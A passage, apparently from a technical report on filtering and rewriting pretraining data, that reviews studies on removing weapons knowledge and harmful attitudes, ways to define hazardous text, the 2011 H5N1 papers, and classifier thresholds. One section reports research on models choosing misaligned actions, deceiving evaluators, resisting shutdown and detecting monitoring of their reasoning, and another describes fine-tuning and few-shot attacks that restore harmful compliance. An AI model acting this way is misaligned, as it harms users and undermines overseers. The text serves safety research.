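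Models that started earlier also saw more rewritten text and refusals, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of timing and quantity. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that more of this material didn't consistently make a model safer. Their capability tests give another reason to rewrite. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the model with rewritten text from the start scored 12.7 percent and the model with only safe text scored 6.0. Their averages across seven tests differed by only about one point, though, and the researchers credit the gains to the quality of the synthetic text.

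### Why deletion might work for facts and fail for attitudes

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that deletion removes precise knowledge but not propensities, because writing abuse or agreeing to a harmful request requires only a certain style of response. A model can learn the elements of that style almost anywhere, including from novels, news reports and arguments about sport. No filter could remove all of those sources and leave a usable corpus.

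If the hypothesis is right, a model pretrained without harmful text should be easy to push into harmful behavior. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on two of Maini's models, one pretrained on ordinary data and the other on data without toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned both for about 1,200 steps on 3,900 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They also tried few-shot attacks, which put examples of a model complying with harmful requests into the prompt. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then graded the answers to 250 new requests on willingness, correctness and detail.

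The filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the ordinary one, and it was substantially more vulnerable to few-shot attacks. The biology filter, by contrast, had withstood 10,000 steps of retraining. Circuit breaking, which is applied after pretraining, did protect Maini's models, so it did more than filtering to prevent compliance with harmful requests.

The hypothesis predicts this result, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The biology models were four times as large as Maini's, and the filters, training data and attacks also differed. O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming that results from such small models will extend to large ones. A more convincing test would be to filter the same corpus once for biology and once for abuse, then attack both models in the same way.

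The difference may also have a simpler explanation, which is that a few thousand examples can teach a model to say yes but can't teach it a field of science. If so, propensities are easy to restore however a developer suppresses them. A pipeline should therefore aim to make bad behavior less likely in ordinary use, and rely on deleting knowledge to resist deliberate retraining.

### Can a model refuse a topic it never learned?

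If models need to read abuse to reject it, they might also need to know about weapons to refuse questions about them. Deleting the hazardous technical detail would then leave a model both less informed and less able to recognize a dangerous request. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tested whether this happens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject.

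They pretrained 1.8-billion-parameter models on four versions of a corpus. The first was unfiltered, and the second left out whole medical documents. In the third, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder. In the fourth, the medical tokens stayed in the input, but the model wasn't trained to predict them (loss masking). They then trained each model to refuse health questions in a single sentence and answer other requests normally, and tested it on questions it hadn't seen. They repeated the refusal training three times with different random seeds.

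The model trained on text with placeholders refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse notably more ordinary requests. The loss-masked model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The model trained on data with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

Rathi and Radford think that refusing a removed subject is easy because the model only has to tell words it has trained on from words it hasn't. That distinction doesn't help with toxicity, because a model pretrained without toxic text has still trained on most of the same words in harmless sentences. The loss-masking result fits this explanation, since the medical words still appeared in that model's input. The explanation may also apply to document filtering, which leaves scattered medical passages in other documents and so makes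 familiar words harder to tell from unfamiliar ones.

Simple classifiers reading the filtered models' activations could separate medical from non-medical text almost as well as in the unfiltered model, and the difference shrank as the models grew. The same kind of classifier had trouble separating neurology papers from infectious disease papers. A filtered model can therefore learn to refuse a whole subject but probably can't learn to refuse only some questions within it.

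A model trained with the hybrid pipeline would have a harder time recognizing which questions to refuse than the models in this experiment did. Rathi and Radford aimed to remove all medical text, but the hazardous core is a tiny part of biology and chemistry. A question about it may consist almost entirely of words the model knows well, so unfamiliarity would be a much weaker signal. The surrounding text could make up for some of this. If the pipeline keeps or rewrites passages about past attacks, arms treaties and the reasons governments restrict certain research, the model can learn which requests are dangerous without learning how to fulfill them. The refusal experiment didn't test this, because its filters were also meant to remove general discussion of medicine.

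A model that fails to refuse may still do little harm if it can't answer correctly. Rathi and Radford's filtered models often gave repetitive, irrelevant or confidently false answers to health questions. For a weapons question, such a reply would be safer than a correct answer, though developers would still prefer a predictable refusal.

### Text that teaches both

Some harmful text doesn't divide neatly into facts and attitudes. Persuasion looks like knowledge because it is a skill, but a model can learn it from advertising, sermons, political speeches and debate manuals. By O'Brien and colleagues' reasoning, deletion should fail here because the sources are so common. Rathi and Radford list both running disinformation campaigns and making bioweapons as things models shouldn't help with, but a filter that worked on medicine may not work on persuasion.

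Fraud is a more mixed case, because an account of a swindle may contain both contempt for the victim, which is an attitude, and a workable method, which is knowledge. Consumer-protection agencies describe the same methods to warn people. None of this belongs to the hazardous core, so the pipeline would keep or rewrite it, but a rewrite that keeps the facts might keep the method too. Maini and colleagues' refusal dialogues seem a better fit, since they also cover fraud, deception and disinformation.

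Writing about misbehaving AI is the best-studied mixed case, and it complicates the hypothesis. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues tested whether models behave worse after reading about AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of text, then gave them thousands of short scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning it served the AI's own goals against those of its developers or users.

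The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI, along with stories about hostile machines, reduced this to 31 percent. On a second set of questions drawn from textbooks, filtering reduced it from 40 to 22 percent. So deletion did weaken a propensity, which we wouldn't expect from O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis.

The filter may have removed knowledge as well, which could reconcile the two. It deleted about 9 percent of the pretraining documents, and Tice and colleagues think the resulting model probably didn't know the reasons an AI might have to deceive. The idea that an AI might protect its goals by misleading its evaluators is fairly specific, and most of the writing about it comes from AI researchers and science fiction. A filter can find such writing much more easily than rudeness.

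Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems still helped more than filtering, reducing misaligned choices to 9 percent on the first set of questions and 6 percent on the second. Many of these documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, so they present the temptation together with the reasons to resist. Maini's rewrites treat hateful material in much the same way.

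Synthetic documents about AI systems behaving badly raised the rate on the first set from 45 to 51 percent but didn't change it on the second. After identical post-training, though, the model trained on these documents was less misaligned than the model trained on ordinary web text. This resembles Li and colleagues' result that early exposure to bad behavior made it easier to correct later. The benefit isn't reliable, however, because Tice and colleagues found that negative documents added later in training could cause increases in misalignment that lasted through post-training.

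Their scenarios are a crude measure because choosing between two written options is very different from acting badly over a long task. The team also trained only one model for each mixture. Good examples in pretraining didn't prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of unsafe data makes it behave badly in general.

Tice and colleagues suggest a hybrid approach to text about misaligned AI, much like the one proposed for weapons. A developer would add positive examples, recontextualize existing discussion and delete selected harmful content. They say filtering may be needed for text such as detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, because a model could use them to work out when someone is watching. They trained a model on filtered data with positive examples added, and it did about as well as one trained with positive examples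 but no filtering. They didn't test all three methods together.

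## Which passages count as the hazardous core?

Developers who define the hazardous core as technical detail that would help a mass-casualty attacker must still decide how much help is too much. Chemistry knowledge and street maps would help an attacker, but nobody proposes deleting them. Developers usually decide with tests that a person or a classifier can apply to a page. Five tests recur in published definitions, and each misclassifies some passages when used alone.

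### Five tests and where they fail

The easiest test is whether a passage covers a hazardous topic. O'Brien and colleagues built their keyword list by having a language model extract key terms from 24,453 papers on dual-use biology that WMDP's makers had gathered. One of the terms was "pathogen", which also appears in restaurant inspection reports. A topic test catches arms treaties and vaccine research along with weapons manuals, and it can miss a passage that describes a dangerous technique without naming a weapon. Chen and colleagues scored documents by how densely they mentioned certain weapons-related names. Adding these scores to their trained classifier didn't consistently improve the balance between safety and usefulness, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the same documents.

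Testing whether a reader could act on the text matches the definition more closely. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) give such a rule for computer security in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They collected passages from GitHub by keyword, had a language model rate each one from 0 to 10, and accepted only those rated 9 or higher. To rate highly, a passage had to contain procedures, details or code that would let a user carry out an offensive operation. Passages that only discussed such operations, without enough detail to perform them, didn't count.

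This wording is close to what the hybrid pipeline needs, but it would still misjudge some text. A safety notice may be full of exact figures that mainly serve to protect workers. An attacker may learn which of several approaches works from a single sentence that contains no procedure, which could save months of failure. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, where the danger comes from specific data such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, from idea hazards, where a general idea is dangerous even without a detailed specification. A rule about procedures catches many data hazards but misses most idea hazards.

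The test many people would use, sparing a passage that adds little to what is easy to find, makes sense only for a particular reader. An expert may need an hour to find something that a novice would never know to look for. Without a particular reader in mind, the test would spare nearly the whole corpus, because a crawler found most of it on the public web. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), the paper behind Anthropic's weapons classifiers, sets out when a model gives a novice serious help. The information must be reliably accurate, because the novice can't check it, and the model must help in specific detail with most of the questions that come up along the way. A model that has learned from thousands of scattered web pages might do all this, even though the pages themselves rarely do.

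Bostrom describes a related danger, the attention hazard, in which pointing to an idea raises the risk even though the idea is already known. A web page that only lists published papers and explains which ones are reliable would be an example. Public availability is also a poor reason to keep a passage in training data, because text that appears on many sites is easy for a model to memorize.

Severity separates weapons that could kill thousands from ordinary crime. Li and colleagues concentrated on agents that could spread from person to person and cause a pandemic, and gave less space to lethal agents that don't spread. But severity depends on how a passage is used, and the same laboratory technique can serve a vaccine maker and an attacker. Severity also has no natural cutoff, so annotators who agree about a pandemic may disagree about an attack that could kill thirty people.

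The last test concerns harmless pieces that become dangerous in combination. Sharma and colleagues include a simplified model that helps to show why this matters. An attacker must complete a series of steps, with a 95 percent chance of success at each step when fully detailed help is available and a 50 percent chance when only half the detail is. Suppose that deleting certain passages halves the detail available for one step. The attacker's overall chance then falls to 0.50 / 0.95, or about 53 percent of what it was. If deletions do the same for ten steps, it falls to

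(0.50 / 0.95)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0016

of what it was, a reduction of about 600 times. A passage that looks unimportant by itself may therefore be worth deleting as one of many. Sharma and colleagues stress that the model is only illustrative, since real steps aren't independent and a novice can recover from mistakes by asking again. The test also has no stopping point. Basic chemistry is one of the pieces too.

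### How published definitions choose among the tests

Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest is general biology and general computer security, which models should keep. The highest is instructions for actual weapons. The middle level is specialist knowledge, such as expert-level virology, which WMDP tests and unlearning is meant to remove. The researchers chose questions about middle-level knowledge that is a precursor, neighbor or component of the most dangerous knowledge, expecting that a model without the middle level would be worse at the highest. They therefore set out to delete a buffer around the hazardous core that is much larger than the core itself.

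For biology, the text to forget and the text to keep were separated by source, so nobody had to judge individual passages. The forget set held the papers used to write the questions. The retain set held papers from across general biology, minus the forget papers and anything that matched a list of excluded keywords. *SHRED* (2026), a paper on unlearning, found that a substantial fraction of the questions depend on knowledge from outside the forget set. In computer security, only 46.1 percent of the correct answers shared even one long word with the forget set. In biology, 92.9 percent did, but many of those matches were coincidental.

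Li and colleagues included some biology that, they write, consists mostly of knowledge a low-skilled person could get from routine online sources. They also argue that developers could safely remove knowledge of historical bioweapons programs, because models need little of it for general biology or for developing countermeasures. They consider only the scientific uses, but historians and arms-control officials use this knowledge too, so the hybrid pipeline would keep most of that history. They didn't try unlearning on chemistry, because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

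They did have to identify the most dangerous material to keep it out of a public test. They asked specialists to flag sensitive questions using their own judgment. Two more specialists checked every biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the set against US export controls. This process removed 122 biology questions. The two models they tested scored about as well on the removed questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, so scores on the public questions seem to track the more dangerous knowledge. But they drew the line using expert opinion and export law, and had no written rule that a classifier could copy.

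Sharma and colleagues wrote rules, which they call a constitution, and published a version for chemical weapons. It decides severity using the lists of chemicals attached to the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. For chemicals on the strictest list, it restricts any conversation about the stages of an attack, from acquiring materials through production to delivery. It also restricts advice on getting around export controls and suppliers' checks on orders. A separate list names harmless subjects, including school chemistry, common medicines, laboratory safety and "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons". Adding training examples based on the harmless list improved the classifiers' robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40 percent.

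The two lists handle some historical documents poorly. A detailed history of a government's weapons program matches the harmful list because it discusses production of a listed chemical, and it is too detailed to count as vague. The rules were also written for conversations, where a person wants something from the model, and a historical document has no such person. Counterfeiting and ransomware are on the harmless list only because this classifier was for chemical weapons. Anthropic's 2026 post *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* illustrates the line between harmful and harmless with an easier example, in which Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making dangerous substances.

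Chen and colleagues applied this approach to pretraining data. In the combination of filters that backfired, the second classifier was a model given the rules only in a prompt. They suspect the definition of harm is too nuanced for simple prompting, and call it an open question how precisely a developer can target dual-use information.

Maini and colleagues scored severity very differently, on a scale from 0 to 5. Brief mentions of weapons or crimes without detail score 3, and detailed references to illegal activities score 4. A score of 5 covers hate speech, violent threats, instructions for harmful acts and the publication of someone's personal information. Specificity raises the score, but a leaked home address can score as high as a method of mass killing. In Bostrom's terms, the top score mixes data hazards with evocation hazards, where the way a text presents something provokes harmful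 states of mind. The scorer also gives a brief reason, and the prompt's examples include "hate speech" and "WMD" (weapons of mass destruction). A developer could sort the top-scoring passages by reason, although "WMD" is only a topic and would also apply to a museum website.

Developers disclose much less about the filters on their released models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card (2025) mentions filtering for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", with filters first used for GPT-4o. An outsider can't tell from this whether the filters remove only weapons instructions or much of virology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss. Halving may suit subjects whose hazardous and harmless passages are hard to tell apart, but the model can still learn from the half that remains. Anthropic's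 summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5, on its Transparency Hub, lists deduplication and classification among its filtering methods but doesn't link them to any kind of content.

### The H5N1 papers

Biosecurity experts have tried to separate hazardous details from the rest of a paper by hand. In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* reporting that they had made viruses derived from H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the papers. In December the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

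The board's reasons resemble the case for the hybrid pipeline. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, and a version that spread easily might have caused a catastrophic pandemic. Health officials needed to know that such a virus was possible, but few of them needed to know how to make it. The government promised to set up a restricted channel to give the details to those who did.

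That channel didn't exist, which was one of the plan's main weaknesses. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 preferred full publication, partly because they doubted that anyone could build a workable system quickly. Scientists monitoring flu in birds also wanted to know which mutations to look for. Fouchier had already described his work at a conference, so some of the information was public.

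The board met again in March to consider revised papers. It now judged that they didn't contain information that would immediately enable misuse, and cited new evidence that knowing the mutations could help surveillance. Fouchier's revision also made it clearer that ferrets infected through the air had not died. The board voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, who voted against, complained that the government had arranged the meeting to favor publication. Both papers appeared that year.

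The strongest reason for publishing applies less to a pretraining filter. Redacting a journal article keeps the details from every scientist, but flu laboratories can still read a paper that was filtered out of a model's training data. The argument that the information was already out applies better, since a filter that deletes a paper may leave its findings in reviews and news reports. The vote also suggests that hazardous passages can be hard to label. Eighteen people had months to think about two papers and still split two to one over one of them, and the majority had changed its view of the danger since December. This kind of knowledge has since become ordinary enough to appear in a public test, WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues list a sample question from it about mutations seen in airborne H5N1 experiments in mammals.

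### Eight kinds of document

The five tests are more useful when applied in order. Topic can select pages for closer review but should never be enough to justify deletion. The labeler next asks whether the activity described could kill a very large number of people and, if so, whether the passage has details that someone attempting it would need and a general account would leave out. A passage that meets both conditions belongs to the core, even if a determined reader could find it elsewhere. Combination is too hard to judge one page at a time, but Li and colleagues' approach to cyberweapons suggests having specialists list the components that are mainly useful for attack. Labelers can then treat details about those components as hazardous even when the passage covers nothing else.

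The table applies this order to eight kinds of document.

| Document | Keep | Rewrite | Delete | Where annotators would differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of an attack | Events, victims, investigation, trial | Long quotations of the attackers' beliefs without comment | Explanations of how they solved technical problems | An analysis of why the attack killed fewer people than planned |
| Policy report | Nearly everything | Usually nothing | An annex with usable technical detail | Specific weaknesses in export controls or supplier checks |
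| Thriller | Plot, characters, most violence | Passages that celebrate mass killing | Accurate technical passages, which are rare | Detail that sounds convincing but may be invented |
| Manifesto with instructions | Little or nothing word for word | Grievances and ideology | The instructions | Instructions for an attack on a smaller scale |
| Vaccine methods paper | Aims, results, routine methods | Nothing | Steps that would also serve to make a dangerous pathogen | Most of the methods section |
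| Textbook chapter | Everything, in most cases | Nothing | A full protocol involving a dangerous agent | Advanced chapters with worked laboratory examples |
| Safety data sheet | Everything | Nothing | Nothing | Exact toxicity figures for the most lethal substances |
| Forum thread | Ordinary questions and answers | Abuse, threats and boasting | Correct advice on a weapon-related step | Short replies that are hazardous only beside the question |

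The vaccine paper is the hardest case because neither the author's purpose nor the style of the text separates it from the core. Its methods are specific by design, and some may work just as well on a more dangerous organism. One reasonable annotator would keep the whole paper, since its experiment is benign and scientists need the technique. Another would delete the steps that carry over. Li and colleagues faced the same choice with research on viral vectors, which are modified viruses that deliver genes in medical treatments. They acknowledged the research's significant medical benefits but chose to remove it because they thought wide public access had little value and could do harm. A developer who disagrees about the value of that access would draw the line elsewhere, and classifying the text more accurately wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

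The history's account of why an attack failed is often its most valuable part for police and historians, but the next attacker can also learn from it what to fix. Under the specificity test, a sentence saying that the attackers lacked the skill to produce their weapon reliably can stay, but a paragraph that identifies the mistake and its correction should go.

Most annotators can't tell whether a technical scene in the thriller is accurate, and the novelist may have changed a detail on purpose. Deleting a convincing but false passage does little harm, but a rewrite might repeat the one detail that happens to be right. For the forum thread, how much text the annotator sees matters more than expertise, because a reply of a few words may answer a dangerous question from several posts earlier, and an annotator who sees only the reply would keep it.

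Manifestos and vaccine papers also differ in intent. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) argue for labeling intent and content separately when moderating chatbot conversations, where a user may seek harmful material without getting it or get it without seeking it. The same separation suits the pipeline. Deletion should depend on content alone, because a dangerous step is equally useful to an attacker wherever it appears. Intent matters more for deciding what to rewrite.

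Their results suggest how much annotators might disagree. Three people labeled 392 conversations using the same detailed written rules, which ran to more than 300 lines for the harassment category alone. They disagreed on the intent label for hate speech in 23 conversations per 1,000. For non-violent crime, a category that ranges from copyright infringement to drug manufacturing, they disagreed in 301 per 1,000, while three language models from different companies, given the same rules, disagreed in 84. The annotators often reacted to alarming words without working through the rules, much as a labeler might flag a sober history because it names a weapon. These were chatbot conversations built around harmful requests, so the rates for web pages could be quite different.

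Berlin and Swanda use disagreement between models to find places where the rules are incomplete. A person then decides each case and adds the ruling to the rules. A developer could do this with a few hundred vaccine papers and forum threads before filtering a corpus. But models can all make the same mistake, such as deleting every paper on viral vectors, so specialists would also need to review the cases where the models agree.

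Some passages will still be hard to classify, so a developer needs a default for them. Deleting them is easier to justify for a downloadable model than for one whose answers the developer also screens.

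## How are the classifiers arranged to sort text three ways?

A definition of the hazardous core is useful only if a program can apply it to hundreds of millions of documents. Developers arrange classifiers in tiers because only programs that use little compute can be run on a whole corpus. An ordinary filter either keeps or deletes each document. The hybrid pipeline must also identify text to rewrite, so it needs a second score.

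### Why one harm score isn't enough

Most filters give each document a single score. Perspective API, a Google service for detecting toxic comments, returns a number from 0 to 1. According to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, the API's documentation recommends filtering at a threshold from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the user's goals. A developer could use two thresholds to sort text three ways, keeping text below the lower one, rewriting text between them and deleting text above the higher one.

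A single toxicity score can't correctly sort a corpus that contains both a racist rant, which should be rewritten, and a calmly written weapons protocol, which should be deleted. The rant is far more toxic, so any threshold low enough to delete the protocol would delete the rant too. A score for technical danger would rate the rant as low as a cake recipe, so the pipeline would keep the rant word for word. The 0-to-5 scale that Maini and colleagues used covers both kinds of harm, but hate speech and instructions for harmful acts share its top score, so both passages would get the same treatment.

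The pipeline needs two scores for each passage. The first, p, is the probability that the passage contains hazardous technical detail. A passage either contains such detail or it doesn't, so p measures the classifier's confidence. The second score measures how harmful the passage's attitude is, on a scale that might run from mild contempt to calls for killing.

| Chance of hazardous detail (p) | Little harmful attitude | Strong harmful attitude |
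|---|---|---|
| Below the deletion threshold | Keep | Rewrite |
| Above the deletion threshold | Delete | Delete |
| Too uncertain to decide at this tier | Pass to a more careful tier | Pass to a more careful tier before any rewriting |

Attitude matters only once a passage has cleared the technical check, where it decides between keeping and rewriting.

### Scoring attitude

The closest tested design to this one is in *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), in which a Microsoft team sorted web pages into safe, topical and toxic. Topical pages discuss a harmful subject without promoting it, as a news report on a riot does. The team objects that filters with only two classes may flag an article on suicide prevention because it contains the word "self-harm". Toxic pages made up 2.1 to 4.1 percent of the web datasets the team examined, and topical pages 3.4 to 10.6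 percent.

Their classifier, HarmFormer, has 149 million parameters. It processes a page once and gives five outputs, one each for hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activities and self-harm. Each output classifies the page as safe, topical or toxic. A developer could add a sixth output for hazardous technical detail and get both of the pipeline's scores from one pass. The existing five wouldn't work for this because the researchers sort by intent, so a neutrally worded weapons protocol might be classified as topical, a class they want to preserve. HarmFormer also takes at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so a long document would have to be split into pieces.

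On toxic pages, HarmFormer reached a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.81. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is high only when both are high. HarmFormer's was 0.85 overall, but it varied from 0.91 for sexual content to 0.51 for hate and violence, where the classifier missed more than half of the toxic pages. Most of its false alarms were pages that report a hateful or violent event without endorsing it. The labels also came from a prompt to GPT-4o, so the scores measure agreement with that prompt. The prompt itself scored 0.83 against human experts on 491 pages. In the hybrid pipeline, a false alarm for attitude would make the rewriting model edit a news report that should have stayed as it was. That is a real loss, but smaller than deleting the report.

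Maini and colleagues scored each text with two classifiers and used the higher score. One was Qwen 2.5-7B, a general language model prompted with the scoring rules. The other was a much smaller model fine-tuned on examples that GPT-4o-mini had scored. The table shows how closely each one's scores matched GPT-4o-mini's on new examples.

| Classifier | Recall for text scored 1 or higher | Recall for text scored 3 or higher | F1 on the exact score |
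|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | 3% | 9% | not applicable |
| Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier | 10% | 26% | not applicable |
| Small fine-tuned model | 77% | 68% | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B with a prompt | 89% | 52% | 0.35 |
| Higher of the last two scores | 95% | 75% | 0.36 |

Taking the higher score caught more unsafe text than either classifier alone, but it was less accurate than the small model at giving the exact score. Maini and colleagues accepted the lower accuracy because they mainly wanted to keep harmful text out of their safest data. Some other language models they tried scored harmless text far too high. One gave an article about motorized sunglasses a 4 for "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure", and another gave a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten a 3 for illegal activity. A similar mistake about attitude would make the pipeline rewrite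 worksheets unnecessarily, but one about technical detail would make it delete them.

Scoring everything with a language model also takes a lot of compute. O'Brien and colleagues use a standard estimate that reading a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes about 6. Qwen, with 7 billion parameters, therefore needs about 14 billion operations to read a token, while training SafeLM, with 1.7 billion, takes about 10 billion per token. If Qwen read the whole corpus, sorting the text took more compute than training SafeLM on it. By the same estimate, HarmFormer could read the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model with less than 1 percent of the compute needed to train that model.

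### Finding technical detail

O'Brien and colleagues began with a word list because looking up words takes almost no compute. They had Llama 3.3, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters, extract terms from papers on dual-use biology, then used a second prompt to have it check whether each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. To remove terms that were too common in general biology, they kept only those with at least 40 percent of their occurrences in the dual-use papers. This left 6,178 terms, and any document containing two or more of them went to the next tier.

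The list caught 98 percent of the test documents that contained proxy knowledge. Its precision was 58 percent on documents from the collections that WMDP's makers assembled, and 44 percent when the researchers added web pages.

Neither number is a good measure of how the list performs on the open web. The added web pages came from about 75,000 that the list had already flagged, so they couldn't reveal hazardous pages that it misses. The 98 percent is effectively the recall for research papers and for versions of them that a model had rewritten in other formats. A forum post that describes the same work in slang might contain only one listed term, or none. The precision is probably too high as well. When Llama 3.3 labeled the 75,000 pages, it found proxy knowledge in only about 8,500, or 11 percent, even though it was told to count borderline cases.

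The second tier was ModernBERT-Large, a small model designed for tasks such as classification, which the researchers fine-tuned on 198,184 labeled documents. They worried that a classifier trained almost entirely on scientific papers would fail on other kinds of text, so they had a model rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams, and also included the labeled web pages. ModernBERT reads up to 8,192 tokens at once, so the researchers split longer documents into chunks and flagged the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold.

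This rule finds a hazardous page buried in a long report, but it also makes false alarms more likely in long documents. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless chunks, it would wrongly flag about 18 percent of harmless 20-chunk documents, since 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18.

The full two-tier arrangement added 0.83 percent to the compute needed to train the model. About half of that went into writing the synthetic lectures, articles and exams, before the classifier had read any of the corpus. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors. Without the word list, ModernBERT would have had to read about twelve times as many web documents. If those documents were similar in length, that would have taken about 2.6 percent of the training compute, which would still be manageable for a developer. A word list saves little compute when the second tier is this small, but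 a great deal when the second tier is a large language model. Sorting would take a smaller share of the total for a bigger model, because training compute grows with the model and the compute needed to read the corpus doesn't.

O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure how accurately their filters sorted the real corpus, because labeling enough of it would have been too much work. They think the false-positive rate was probably high, and a random sample of the deleted text supports this. The sample included a report on oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant, an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that COVID-19 had cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting source code. Both tiers had flagged all three. Translation exercises were also a problem, because ModernBERT had been trained only on English text.

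### Why a stronger second tier made the filter worse

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic compared a wider range of classifiers. The one that took the least compute counted names from a list of weapons-related terms. FastText scored a document from its words and pairs of neighboring words. A third method compared two language models, one of which had been trained on harmful weapons text, and flagged a document if it was much more predictable to that model than to the other. The two best classifiers both applied written rules about harmful content. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large Anthropic model given the rules in a prompt, had an F1 score of 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on labeled examples scored 0.94. Running Sonnet on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so the smaller model was used instead.

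F1 depends on the share of documents that are hazardous, so a classifier that scores 0.96 on a test set can score much lower on a corpus where hazardous documents are rarer. Suppose half the test documents are hazardous and the classifier gets 4 percent of each kind wrong, which gives an F1 of 0.96. In a corpus of a million documents with 2,000 hazardous ones, the same classifier would flag 1,920 hazardous documents and 39,920 harmless ones, so its precision would be under 5 percent.

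A second classifier can raise recall or precision, depending on how a developer connects it to the first. In parallel, the filter flags a document if either classifier does, so recall rises and precision usually falls. Maini's rule of taking the higher score works this way. In series, the second classifier scores only the documents that the first has flagged, and the filter deletes a document only if both flag it. Precision usually rises, but recall can only fall, because the second classifier may fail to flag a hazardous document and never receives the ones that the first missed.

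Chen and colleagues added the list of names in parallel and Sonnet in series. Sonnet should have saved harmless documents from deletion, but this was the combination that left the trained model with a slightly higher weapons score than no filtering. Sonnet must have cleared much of the text that taught the model the answers. The score may have ended up above the unfiltered model's only because of variation between training runs, since clearing every document would have had the same effect as no filtering.

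The F1 scores misled Chen and colleagues partly because of how they made their test documents. They had no labeled web pages, so they had Sonnet write the documents. The harmless ones were its answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and the harmful ones were answers that a version of Sonnet trained without refusals gave to WMDP questions. Telling these answers apart is much easier than noticing a useful paragraph in a long review article. The smaller model may also have had an advantage because it learned what counts as harmful from labeled examples.

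A prompt that works well with one model can do much worse with another. The prompt Mendu and colleagues developed using GPT-4o scored 0.83 with that model, 0.64 with Google's Gemini 2 Flash and 0.35 with Gemma 2, a smaller Google model. A developer adding a tier should therefore test it on real web documents that the previous tier has passed along. Another check is to train small models on the filtered text, which is the check that exposed the problem at Anthropic.

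### Where to set the deletion threshold

Once the last tier has produced p, the developer still has to decide how high p must be to justify deletion. Let B be the cost of losing a harmless document and L the cost of leaving a hazardous one in the corpus. Deleting a document is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of deletion is (1 − p) × B. Keeping it is a mistake only if it is hazardous, so the expected cost of keeping it is p × L. Deletion is the better choice when

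p × L > (1 − p) × B,

which rearranges to

p > B / (B + L).

If missing a hazardous document is 50 times as bad as losing a harmless one, then L = 50B and the threshold is 1/51, or about 0.02. The pipeline should delete even a document that is 98 percent likely to be harmless. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 0.5.

A developer can also use L and B to decide when a document should go to another tier. A perfect check would eliminate the expected loss from the better immediate decision, so it is worthwhile when both p × L and (1 − p) × B exceed the cost of the check. Suppose that L = 50B and that a careful reading costs a tenth of B, the loss from discarding a harmless document. Documents with p between 0.002 and 0.9 should then go to the next tier, and the developer can decide on the rest immediately. Real checks make mistakes, so the range worth checking would be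 narrower.

Published thresholds don't come from this calculation. O'Brien and colleagues chose 0.0105 because it removed about 5 percent of the annealing data. By this calculation, that threshold would mean that missing a hazardous document was about 94 times as bad as losing a harmless one. Chen and colleagues' threshold of 0.939 would mean that losing a harmless document was about 15 times as bad as missing a hazardous one, which surely nobody at Anthropic believes. They chose it based on how the trained models performed.

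The rule also works only if the score is a true probability, so that about 2 in every 100 documents scored 0.02 are hazardous. Classifiers often fail this test because hazardous text is more common in their training examples than in the corpus. About a third of ModernBERT's training documents contained proxy knowledge, compared with about 11 percent of the web pages that Llama 3.3 labeled. A developer can correct for this with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

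corrected odds = odds from the score × (odds in the corpus / odds in the training examples)

For a score of 0.0105, this gives 0.0106 × (0.129 / 0.517) ≈ 0.0026, or about a 0.3 percent chance that the document is harmful. If the classifier's scores were accurate on its own training mixture, O'Brien's filter may therefore have been deleting documents that were 99.7 percent likely to be harmless.

Choosing B and L is harder than the algebra. Losing a paper on vaccine methods does more harm than losing one of ten thousand similar product reviews, so B should vary by document. L depends on what happens to the document next and on what else is in the corpus, since missing one document matters less if the same detail survives in twenty others.

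### One million documents

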